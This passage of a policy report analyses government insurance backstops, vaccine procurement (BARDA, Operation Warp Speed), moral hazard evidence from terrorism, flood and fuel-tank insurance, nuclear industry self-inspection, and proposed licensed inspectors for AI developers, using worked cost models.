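Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) that same month to fund the development stage too. Suppose, for example, that a vaccine costs $200 million to develop, has a 30% chance of working, and would then cost $300 million to manufacture. A company paid only on delivery would need a price of about $967 million to break even on average, because revenue from successful vaccines has to cover the failures. If BARDA pays half the development cost, the break-even price falls to about $633 million.

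The government's average cost is $290 million under both contracts. Under the first, though, the company's investors lose $200 million if the vaccine fails, and a small company may not find any investors willing to risk that. Under the second, taxpayers bear half the loss. The company also has less reason to abandon a bad project early, so BARDA has to judge for itself whether the work is going well.

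Through Operation Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, the government bought COVID-19 vaccines and paid for factories while trials were still under way, so companies could manufacture doses that they might have to throw away. Moderna received about $2.5 billion for development and a first 100 million doses. Pfizer took no federal development money, but the government agreed to pay it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine was authorised. Altogether the programme committed roughly $18 billion in 2020.

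The government backed six vaccines, two for each of three technologies. If each vaccine had a 40% chance of success, independent of the others, all six would fail about 5% of the time. If vaccines using the same technology always succeeded or failed together, the chance of total failure would be 22%, or 60% if all six used a single technology. Diversifying therefore reduced the risk of total failure, just as an insurer reduces its risk by covering customers whose losses are not correlated. Regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December 2020, and four of the six eventually reached Americans.

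One study that the Congressional Research Service cites estimates that vaccination prevented 235,000 deaths in the United States by September 2021, and another puts the number above 400,000 over a similar period. On the smaller estimate, $18 billion is about $77,000 per death prevented. This understates the programme's cost per death prevented, because some vaccines would have arrived without it, only later. But even if early purchasing prevented only a tenth of those deaths, the cost was about $770,000 each, far below the $5 million at which the Congressional Budget Office valued a life in its nuclear estimates.

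Insurance payments to the families would not have produced a vaccine. At $5 million per death, payments for 235,000 deaths would also have totalled more than $1.1 trillion, over ten times the annual limit of the terrorism insurance programme.

### When the buyer chooses badly or changes its mind

A government that buys defences in advance has to guess the threat, whereas an insurance fund can pay for losses that nobody foresaw in detail. In 1976 the government prepared for a swine flu epidemic that did not come. BioShield bought mainly against anthrax, smallpox and radiation, so it had no coronavirus vaccine to offer in 2020. Warp Speed could target the right virus because it had already arrived, but COVID-19 had killed about 300,000 Americans by the time the first vaccine was ready. Buying general tools, such as technologies that companies can adapt to a new virus, reduces the need to guess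 but does not remove it.

Stockpiled vaccines also expire. The federal stockpile once held about 20 million doses of a newer smallpox vaccine that protects against mpox. Officials did not replace the old doses, so only about 2,400 usable ones were on hand when mpox began to spread in the United States in 2022. Paying for a factory does not guarantee that it will work. BARDA had supported a plant in Baltimore as emergency capacity since 2012, but in 2021 workers there contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine.

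A company with only one possible customer also has to trust that customer for years. BioShield's original ten-year fund gave companies some assurance, although Congress diverted part of the money to other uses. Since the fund ended, companies have depended on yearly budgets.

Government policy on funding vaccine makers can change quickly. BARDA awarded Moderna $176 million in July 2024 and $590 million in January 2025 to develop a bird flu vaccine, but the next administration cancelled both awards in May 2025, according to Times News Global's *Moderna Loses $766 Million for Bird Flu Vaccine Development Amid Controversy* (2025). An early trial in 300 adults had just shown a strong immune response.

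In August 2025 the health department ended 22 more BARDA contracts, worth about $500 million. All involved mRNA, which gives cells instructions for making part of a virus and is used in the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections such as flu and COVID-19. *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* (Madad, 2025) calls the decision a dangerous reversal. Other critics point out that companies can adapt these vaccines quickly when a virus mutates.

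Marty Makary, who then led the Food and Drug Administration, gave a different defence of the cuts, saying that the companies had made over $50 billion from mRNA vaccines and could pay for their own research, according to BioSpace's *FDA's Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines but Says Companies 'Can Fund Their Own Research'* (2026). His argument is reasonable for vaccines with a commercial market, such as those for seasonal flu, but much weaker for bird flu, which had infected about 70 Americans by mid-2025. Moderna can afford to develop a bird flu vaccine, but past profits do not give it a reason to spend money on a product with no buyers.

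### The compensation programmes in 2026

Kennedy, who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office (The Jerusalem Post, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*), wants to change both compensation programmes. In January 2026 he removed at least four of the nine members of the commission that advises on the programme for routine vaccines, according to *RFK Jr. Revamps Commission That Advises on Vaccine Injury Program* (2026) in The Defender, which belongs to the group he founded.

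The secretary can add injuries to the Vaccine Injury Table by regulation, though opponents can challenge a change in court. Some people have speculated that Kennedy will try to add autism. In slides for an immunisation conference in May 2026, Orenstein roughly estimated that awards of $100,000 to each of 5.4 million autistic Americans would cost $540 billion, more than 100 times what the fund holds. The actual cost would be far smaller, because a change to the table reopens claims only for injuries from the previous eight years. Even so, awards to a tenth of those 5.4 million people would cost more than ten times what the fund holds. One official can therefore greatly increase what the fund owes, whereas an insurer's obligation to pay depends on a contract.

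The emergency programme may become more generous. It has never had a table of COVID-19 vaccine injuries, so every claimant has had to prove the cause. In May 2026 Erica Samp, whose claim HRSA had refused, sued to make the department produce a table, and the court paused the case while officials work on one, according to Malone News' *Kennedy Can End Big Pharma's COVID Immunity With a Signature* (2026). The department planned to propose the rule in November and take public comments into January 2027, according to The MAHA Report's *HHS Secretary Kennedy Proposes New List of Covid Vaccine Injuries*. Both outlets campaign against current vaccine policy. A new table would give newly eligible people another year to file, which could help some of the 2,633 whose COVID-19 claims came too late. It would leave the manufacturers' immunity in place. In 2024 Kennedy endorsed a bill to end that immunity,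 but he has not ended it in office.

The government still arranges some vaccine purchases in advance. In 2026 the CDC signed contracts with Pfizer for up to $1.24 billion of COVID-19 vaccines, according to The Defender's *HHS Says No Decision on COVID Vaccine Deal With Pfizer*. Kennedy replied in June that HHS had bought nothing and had not decided to buy. The contracts set the terms for later orders but leave the quantity open. This suits the buyer and may be enough for a vaccine that Pfizer already sells to pharmacies, but a company deciding whether to develop a defence against a disease that has not yet spread would need a firmer promise.

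## Does government cover weaken the incentive to prevent disasters?

Most federal schemes charge careful and careless firms the same price. The vaccine tax does not depend on a product's safety record, and insurers pay nothing for terrorism reinsurance until after an attack. A flat price gives a firm less reason to prevent a disaster, but the size of the effect depends on how much the firm would have lost without the cover. The effect may be small for a firm that could never have paid for the harm.

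### A firm that can cause more harm than it can pay for

Suppose a firm is worth $10 billion, counting the future profits its owners expect. Each year it has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of harm to other people. A safety system costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so society would gain $300 million a year after paying for the system.

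The owners can lose only $10 billion, so their own expected loss is $100 million a year. The system would save them $50 million, and they do not buy it.

If the government covers all losses above a $1 billion retention and charges the same fee whether or not the firm has the system, the owners' expected loss falls to $10 million a year. The system would then save them only $5 million.

If the fee instead tracks the risk accurately, the firm pays $990 million a year without the system (1% of $99 billion) and $495 million with it. The firm also saves $5 million on its retention, so it gains $500 million in total, the same as society, and buys the system.

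| | Expected yearly cost without the system | Expected yearly cost with it | Firm's gain | Does it spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| Flat-priced government cover | $10 million plus the fee | $5 million plus the same fee | $5 million | No |
| Fee that tracks the risk | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |

Flat-priced cover does not change the decision here, because the firm would not have bought the system anyway. It can change decisions about cheaper precautions. If a measure that halved the risk cost $20 million a year, the firm would buy it only if it had no cover.

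Flat-priced cover weakens the incentive to prevent accidents more when the firm is rich. A company worth $200 billion could pay for the whole accident, so it would gain the full $500 million from buying the system if it had no cover, but only $5 million if it had cover, which is too little to justify buying it. In 2025 Trout found little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, so cheap government cover could remove an incentive that liability law already gives them. Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) adds that a large enough catastrophe, or a collapse in investors' confidence, could still leave these developers unable to pay.

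The $10 billion firm would not voluntarily buy cover at the accurate fee. Even with the safety system, it would pay $700 million a year for the system, the fee and its expected retention, compared with an expected loss of $100 million if it stayed uninsured. The law would therefore have to make cover compulsory. A firm that earned less than $700 million a year from the activity would then give it up, which is a good result if the risk estimate is right but an expensive mistake if it is much too high.

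### Who can measure the risk?

The result depends on someone being able to measure the firm's risk and how the safety system changes it. The measurement can be imperfect, because the firm will buy the system as long as the government recognises at least about 40% of the true reduction in risk. The fee then falls by enough to cover the system's cost.

Official estimates can be wrong by more than that. In the 1970s, according to Trout, nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which was within the right order of magnitude. A contemporary government report put the rate at one in 20,000 years. If the government in the model underestimated the risk by the same factor of 50, the system would reduce the firm's fee by only about $10 million. This is one favourable example from an author who works for an insurer, but it suggests that people with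 their own money at stake can estimate a rare risk from very little data.

A government may also know the risk and choose not to charge for it. *Co-Managing Natural Catastrophic Risks by the Insurance Industry and Government* (Liao, Whitlock and colleagues, 2026) compares natural disaster insurance in 13 countries and US states. It explains that one of the public sector's main roles is to let some policyholders subsidise others, which keeps cover available. This helps people on flood plains who could not afford the full price of insurance, but it weakens the price signal about the risk of living there.

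A high fee could make some firms less safe. Trout cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms short of money. If a $990 million fee forced the firm to cut its maintenance budget, the assessor would also have to notice the cut.

### What terrorism and flood insurance show

The evidence of moral hazard under the terrorism programme is weaker than some descriptions suggest. Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and say there is evidence that it has created moral hazard. They cite *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011), which calls its own evidence "tentative". That study compared two kinds of insurance within the United States, and found that insurers were much less diversified in terrorism cover than in ordinary property cover, which the government does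 not reinsure. Trout's 2025 article wrongly describes it as a comparison with other countries' programmes.

An earlier paper, Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther's *Corporate Demand for Insurance* (2010), shows how such a test works. It used 2007 data from the insurance broker Marsh on 1,808 large American companies, of which 1,064 had terrorism cover. The researchers could match 421 of the contracts to 15 insurers. An insurer that takes on one very large customer could lose heavily on that customer, so it should charge extra. The insurers charged extra for property cover, but the researchers found no such increase for terrorism cover.

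Free federal reinsurance could explain the difference, since the government would pay much of a large loss. So could insurers' duty to offer terrorism cover to every commercial customer, which makes it harder for them to spread the risk. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues accept that their result fits either explanation. With only 15 insurers, a real increase may also have been too small to detect.

Neither study measured what building owners do to protect their buildings. Douglas Holtz-Eakin (2005), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Senate in *Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* that subsidised cover weakens owners' incentive to strengthen buildings, install better security or move operations to safer places. He said the size of this effect "is unknown". He suggested charging premiums that reflect the cost of the risk, or letting the federal reinsurance programme expire.

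Precautions against terrorism also differ from precautions against accidents. If one owner installs barriers, attackers may choose the building next door, so fewer precautions do not always mean more harm overall. By contrast, installing better valves at one chemical plant does not make an explosion at another more likely.

In a 2010 paper, Michel-Kerjan and colleagues estimated that a 10% price rise would reduce the amount of terrorism cover that companies buy by only about 2.4%. This suggests that the government could charge a modest fee for its backstop without companies giving up much of their cover. But the estimate comes from large companies that had already bought the insurance, and it may not hold for small firms or for a much larger price rise.

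Subsidised flood insurance is a standard example of moral hazard. In *Insuring Against Terror?* (2003), a Yale Law Journal article, Manns calls federal programmes of this kind "rife with moral hazards". Trout, citing later research from Germany and the United States, thinks the flood programme's underpricing would probably cause moral hazard if human psychology did not counteract it. Anxious people tend to buy insurance and may also be the ones who take precautions, such as moving the boiler upstairs. Overconfident people often go without insurance. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues note that 41% of the homes damaged in the 2005 hurricanes had too little insurance or none.

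This evidence offers little reassurance about technology companies. A family that loses its home suffers even if the insurer pays for everything, so it still has a reason to prevent the damage, but a company's accident may hurt only strangers. Trout therefore expects moral hazard to be greater in liability insurance, and says it is unclear whether the psychological patterns found among consumers also apply to firms.

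### Fuel tanks and oil wells

The clearest evidence that flat-priced government cover leads to more accidents comes from underground fuel tanks. States chose different ways to pay for leaks. Michigan, for example, required private insurance, while Indiana and Illinois relied on the state for inspection and clean-up, according to the R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*.

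*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) examines what happened when a state ended its government programme and tank owners had to use private insurance instead. The frequency of leaks fell by more than 20%. Over eight years, the change prevented more than 3,000 leaks in that state, saving over $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental harm. Private insurers had given owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed. *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, a Cato Institute article by the same researchers, explains that government programmes such as clean-up funds and bank deposit insurance do not match each customer's premium to the risk.

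Texas offers a test of the judgment-proof problem. From 2001 it required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what they could pay themselves. Insurers set premiums partly by each driller's safety record, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that small firms then produced less and did much less environmental damage. The requirement worked partly because most of the production they gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records.

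Both studies support the model, but under conditions that suit insurers. The prevented leaks would have cost about $130,000 on average, and there were thousands of them, so an insurer could learn which tanks tended to fail. It could also inspect a tank for much less than the cost of a leak. An insurer covering a $100 billion accident that has never happened would have to judge the safety system without such a record.

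### Can insurers act as regulators?

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from its record that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage firms to reduce the risks. Trout's 2026 article replies to them but concedes a good deal. Cyber insurers long relied on annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. After some attacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, because the findings could be evidence of negligence. This may have reduced the company's liability, but it also made it harder for the company to learn from the attack.

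Trout argues that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require protections such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, which suggests that insurers price the risk well overall. But an insurer can profit by getting the average premium right even if its customers remain as easy to attack as before. The scanning and required protections are better evidence that insurers help prevent attacks, although they do not show how many attacks were prevented.

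Crude pricing can still do some good. If an insurer charges an AI company by how widely it deploys its systems, the company has a reason to deploy them less, even though careful and careless companies pay the same rate. In the model, this kind of fee would lead the firm to consider a smaller operation but not to buy the safety system.

Trout's 2025 article explains when insurers can do better than this. Because insurance creates moral hazard, it can make firms more careful on balance only if something else had already made them too careless. The judgment-proof problem is one possible cause. Firms may also spend too little on safety research because competitors can copy the results, and managers may ignore a rare accident that will probably happen after they have left. An annual premium puts part of that future loss in this year's accounts.

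Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt people who are not the firm's customers. A toolmaker that injures its customers will lose sales, but people living near a nuclear plant cannot penalize its owner by buying elsewhere. Trout also expects insurers to be more useful when the law makes the firm liable without proof of negligence, because they then gain less from hiring lawyers to dispute blame.

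The incentive to prevent disasters also depends on how the insurance market is structured. Competing insurers have little reason to fund safety research that helps their rivals as well. A single specialised insurer, or a mutual owned by its customers, can keep more of the benefit. A captive insurer is a poor substitute because it belongs to the company whose safety it is supposed to judge.

Trout's historical examples are encouraging but hard to interpret. US workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers liable and insurers sent inspectors into factories. Serious safety incidents at US nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout partly credits insurers. But technology improved in both cases, and nuclear plants also had a federal regulator that tightened its rules. The fuel-tank study is better evidence of the effect of insurance itself,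 because it examined a specific change in who provided the cover.

A low federal backstop would weaken even a good insurer's incentive to encourage safety. Suppose a private insurer covers the model firm's losses between $1 billion and $6 billion, and the government covers the rest for a flat fee. The accident would cost the insurer $5 billion, so the safety system reduces its expected claims by $25 million a year. The insurer could offer a discount of at most $25 million. Including the reduction in its own expected losses, the firm would gain $30 million, far less than the system costs.

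The government could instead tie its own fee to the insurer's price. If the insurer halved its premium, the government would also halve its $940 million fee, and the firm would gain the full $500 million. But an insurer that wrongly credited the firm with a working safety system would lose $25 million a year in premiums, while the government would lose $470 million. Insurers competing for customers would be tempted to be lenient. The arrangement would work only if the private insurer bore a much larger share of the loss or the government checked the insurer's assessments.

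### If the government would pay anyway

The analysis above assumes that a firm without government cover expects no help, which may be unrealistic. Trout and colleagues argue that a government cannot credibly promise never to rescue an important industry or help the victims of a disaster. In 2025 the president's AI adviser ruled out a federal bailout for AI, but a later administration might decide otherwise in a crisis. If firms and insurers already expect help, explicit cover may change their behaviour less than the model suggests, and if well priced, it could make them more careful.

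Suppose the model firm's owners believe there is an 80% chance that the government would rescue the company after an accident and leave their shares intact. Their expected loss falls from $100 million to $20 million a year, and the safety system would save them $10 million a year. They would save only $5 million under flat-priced cover with a $1 billion retention, so replacing the implied promise with explicit cover would slightly weaken their incentive to install the system. With a $5 billion retention, they would save $25 million, so explicit cover would strengthen the incentive. The accurate fee would still give them a much stronger incentive than any of these arrangements.

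A promise to help victims affects incentives differently from a promise to rescue the firm. If the accident bankrupts the firm, its owners lose $10 billion whether or not taxpayers later rebuild the victims' homes. Expected aid for victims mostly makes people outside the firm less likely to insure themselves or to demand that the firm carry more cover.

Supporters can point to cases where an explicit federal promise led private companies to bear more of the loss. RAND economist Lloyd Dixon argued in 2007 that the federal terrorism insurance programme saves taxpayers money, because insurers protected from the largest losses can cover more of the smaller, likelier attacks (*RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, Claims Journal, 2007). Trout makes a similar argument about both terrorism and nuclear power.

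However, more insurance does not necessarily lead to more precautions. Holtz-Eakin argued that the terrorism programme shifts the cost of attacks from property owners to taxpayers, and that the total cost might be lower without it because owners would do more to limit the damage. Dixon's claim and this one can both be true, because the programme may save taxpayers money compared with bailouts after every attack but probably costs them some compared with no federal help at all.

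An explicit promise of government cover does not always replace the implicit one. Dixon noted that cover for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks remained rare even with the programme, so businesses might still look to Congress for help after the worst attacks. The nuclear law leaves a similar gap for losses above the industry's layer of cover.

Still, if the government promises cover explicitly, it can set conditions while firms want that cover. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, transparency rules or premiums. The government gives up this advantage if it provides a backstop without conditions.

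### Harm that money cannot repair

When money can't repair the harm from a disaster, a financial scheme helps only if it makes the disaster less likely. Trout and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct, health-related losses in the United States alone. They also report that some experts fear humans could lose control of advanced AI and, in the extreme case, go extinct.

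Ordinary insurance gives a weak incentive here, because premiums reflect what the insurer would pay rather than the harm done. Suppose the model firm also has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a pandemic that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, ten times that of the accident. If the firm's policy pays at most $5 billion, the insurer's expected cost from the pandemic is only $5 million a year, so it would offer at most that much for a measure that removed the danger. If the disaster left nobody to make a claim, the insurer would save nothing by preventing it.

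A government could charge a firm for the full expected harm of its activity, including the part the firm could never pay. If a firm worth $10 billion had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm, the fee would be $10 billion a year, and the firm would presumably stop the activity. But nobody can check the estimated chance against experience. An official who put it at one in 100,000 would charge $100 million a year, and the firm might carry on.

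Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, has proposed that courts charge firms for such risks. A firm that caused a smaller accident would owe extra damages if the same conduct could have led to a catastrophe. This would give firms a reason to prevent disasters that nobody could sue them for. But if the model firm had one such accident every ten years on average, a court would have to award $100 billion each time to match the $10 billion of expected harm a year. That is ten times what the firm is worth, so it would again be judgment-proof.

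Conditions on cover can make a firm take precautions even when the price of cover does not. If the law forbids the firm to operate without cover, an insurer or the government can require the safety system, send people to check that it works, and stop the activity by refusing cover. They can do this without having enough money to compensate the victims, but someone has to know which precautions would prevent the catastrophe. An insurer that would pay no more than $5 billion has little financial reason to find out.

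## Can industry bodies and licensed inspectors prevent disasters?

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, other reactor owners knew how to judge a plant's safety and had a strong reason to do it, because another meltdown could turn the public against nuclear power and lead regulators to close every reactor in the country. That December, the owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. Some lawmakers now want private inspectors to check AI systems too, but these inspectors would be licensed businesses that developers hire.

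### How reactor owners check each other

About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies, who know from their own work which shortcuts people take. They watch shifts in the control room, follow maintenance crews and question managers. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its ratings from the public, but nuclear companies' chief executives see each other's at an annual meeting. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO, treats the embarrassment of ranking low among peers as one of the institute's main tools.

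Ratings also affect what owners pay for insurance. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants, clean-up and the cost of long shutdowns. It requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets prices, whereas the price of the industry's shared liability layer doesn't depend on ratings.

INPO cannot fine an operator or close a plant, so it relies on the federal regulator, the NRC, which can do both. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and the owner did little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees argues that operators take INPO seriously partly because they fear what the NRC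 would do if INPO failed.

The NRC can read INPO's reports. A campaign group sued for copies of some of them, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them confidential because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Secrecy probably makes operators more honest with the inspectors, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out how INPO rated it.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

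US reactors have become much more reliable since 1980, when the average reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. The average is now less than once a year. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% for most of this century. Serious incidents have also become much rarer.

It is as hard to credit INPO with these gains as to credit insurers, because the NRC tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans in the same years, and operators gained experience with their plants. Every US operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) found that safety did not get worse when plants passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets,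 and improved by some measures.

INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably helped make nuclear plants safer, since in cases like Peach Bottom it put pressure on managers that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) alone had not applied. But nobody has shown that INPO would have worked without the NRC.

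### Self-regulation without inspectors

The US chemical industry tried a weaker version after a 1984 gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years after the leak, the industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. For more than a decade, though, the association did not require outside inspections or expel members that ignored the codes.

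*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. Joining improved a company's reputation even if the company changed nothing, so companies with bad records had the most to gain from joining and little reason to improve. The industry's trade association began requiring outside audits in the 2000s.

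The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own factory, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

AI developers share some of the reactor owners' interest in each other's safety because, as Trout points out, an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. But most reactor owners in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching each other to run a plant well. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They also have no equivalent of the NRC, although the government used export controls in 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models.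 An AI version of INPO would therefore start with less trust between members and weaker regulatory backing.

### Trading legal protection for scrutiny

A government can also reward companies that agree to be inspected. The SAFETY Act of 2002, which CSIS cites as a precedent for AI, does this for anti-terrorism products and services. After September 11, companies feared that if a scanner failed to stop an attack, the victims' lawsuits would ruin them. The act lets a company submit its product to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the evidence that it works and can grant either of two levels of protection from these lawsuits.

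Suppose the department approves an airport scanner at the lower level, called designation, and requires the maker to carry $50 million of liability insurance. The scanner then misses a bomb that causes $500 million of harm. The maker's liability stops at $50 million, and victims cannot win punitive damages. At the higher level, called certification, the maker would probably owe nothing. Victims could overcome its defence only by proving that it had deceived the department or acted with wilful misconduct when it applied.

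The SAFETY Act's liability protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that the event was an act of terrorism, and no court has fully tested it. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel he fired from, argued that the law protected it because its security contractor was certified. MGM settled for up to $800 million, most of it from insurers, before any court ruled on that argument.

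A weakness of the comparison with AI is that an AI system may itself cause the harm, whereas a failed scanner only misses a bomb. Protecting the scanner's maker should lead to more scanners, but legal protection for an AI developer removes a reason to be careful, and the inspection has to make up for that lost incentive.

### Four plans for licensed AI inspectors

The AI version of this bargain is the independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that government licenses to check AI systems or developers against risk standards. Its main promoter is the nonprofit Fathom. Supporters argue that private inspectors can hire scarce experts and change their tests quickly. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator."

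Two states have passed laws on IVOs, and Virginia has ordered a study.

| Plan | Must developers use an inspector? | What does verification do in court? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut pilot | No | A developer can use it as evidence in some private lawsuits | Law, starts October 2027 |
| Ohio House Bill 628 | No | Creates a presumption that the developer is not liable | No committee vote after three hearings in March |
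| California SB 813 | No | Makes an audit relevant but not conclusive | Law, takes effect January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes, for the largest | Its purpose is compliance with federal rules | Not passed |

Connecticut's governor signed its law on June 2. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs for a pilot from October 1, 2027, to March 31, 2031. If a verified AI model injures someone who then sues, the developer can show the court that the model passed, unless the developer acted recklessly, misled the inspector or ignored a correction that the inspector required. Verification does not protect the developer from enforcement by the state.

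The law lets a court hear evidence of verification but doesn't set its weight, so a jury could ignore it. CSIS, however, says the pilot gives verification "defined evidentiary weight". Under the law, each applicant also proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, along with its own measurements and targets, and the department decides whether to approve the plan. Two inspectors could therefore apply different standards to the same danger, although CSIS says the state sets the safety goals and the inspectors work out how to test for them.

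The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it starts. That may be enough time to find out whether any companies took part, but it is hardly enough to learn whether verified models cause fewer serious accidents.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* offers developers much more. It would have the attorney general license IVOs for specific risks. If a verified system caused an injury of the kind the inspector had checked for, the court would presume that the developer was not liable. The victim could overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing evidence" that the developer had committed one of several listed wrongs and that this had caused the injury. These wrongs include reckless misconduct, misleading the inspector and failing to report newly discovered risks, but not ordinary carelessness.

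Analysts at the Ohio Legislative Service Commission expect the presumption to affect very few lawsuits in the near term. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists six witnesses in favour, one "interested party" and no opponents. The bill will lapse at the end of December, when the current legislature's term ends, unless it passes first.

California's original bill would have given developers of certified AI an even bigger reward, immunity from civil lawsuits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Legislators removed that immunity before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, although CSIS still describes the bill as a "liability safe harbor". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says only that an audit under a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit, not that the system must have passed.

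A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for choosing California's inspectors. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a second bill the same day to create a public register of AI auditors.

### The federal bill

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, would make inspection compulsory. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license the IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire one to audit them. CSIS adds that the audits would take place every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

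On July 23 the two representatives introduced a revised version of the draft's main provisions as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would reserve IVO assessments for "very large" developers, meaning those with over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development in the previous three years. Developers with over $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of such spending would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety plans. Neither the developer nor that auditor could have a financial interest in the other.

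The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An inspector would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. A model that brought $100 billion of benefits a year would pass this test even with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected harm is only $10 billion a year.

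The rules on losing a licence are better designed. Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke an inspector's licence if a verified system caused material harm of the kind the inspector was supposed to prevent, unless the public interest required giving the inspector a chance to fix the problem. The federal bill makes an exception for an inspector that reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored, so an inspector's best protection would be to report weaknesses and recommend fixes.

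LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to committee the day it was introduced. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised the bill, that it would not override stronger state laws, and that neither it nor any rival has become law. The bill, like the terrorism insurance bills, will lapse in early January if it has not passed.

### Will developers shop for a lenient inspector?

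Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own inspectors will look for lenient ones. CSIS reports that he compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis, when banks selling risky bonds took their business to whichever agency would rate the bonds highly.

Suppose a developer faces $20 million a year in injury claims, and precautions costing $8 million a year would halve its accidents. A strict inspector insists on those precautions, while a lenient one asks for paperwork that costs $1 million and prevents no accidents. A presumption like Ohio's then removes three-quarters of the remaining claims.

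| Developer's choice | Spending on safety or paperwork | Claims it still pays | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspector, no precautions | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| No inspector, takes precautions | $8 million | $10 million | $18 million |
| Strict inspector | $8 million | $2.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Lenient inspector | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |

Without an IVO law, the developer would take the precautions, because $18 million is less than $20 million. With the law, it would hire the lenient inspector and have twice as many accidents. Strong legal protection combined with weak inspection can therefore be worse than no scheme. Connecticut and California carry less of this risk because they offer so little protection, but few developers may take part for the same reason.

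CSIS replies that rating agencies were "supervised by no one", whereas IVOs would need a public licence. This overstates the contrast. US regulators had officially recognised certain rating agencies since 1975, and financial rules relied on their ratings, which is partly why banks wanted high ones. However, serious supervision began only in 2007.

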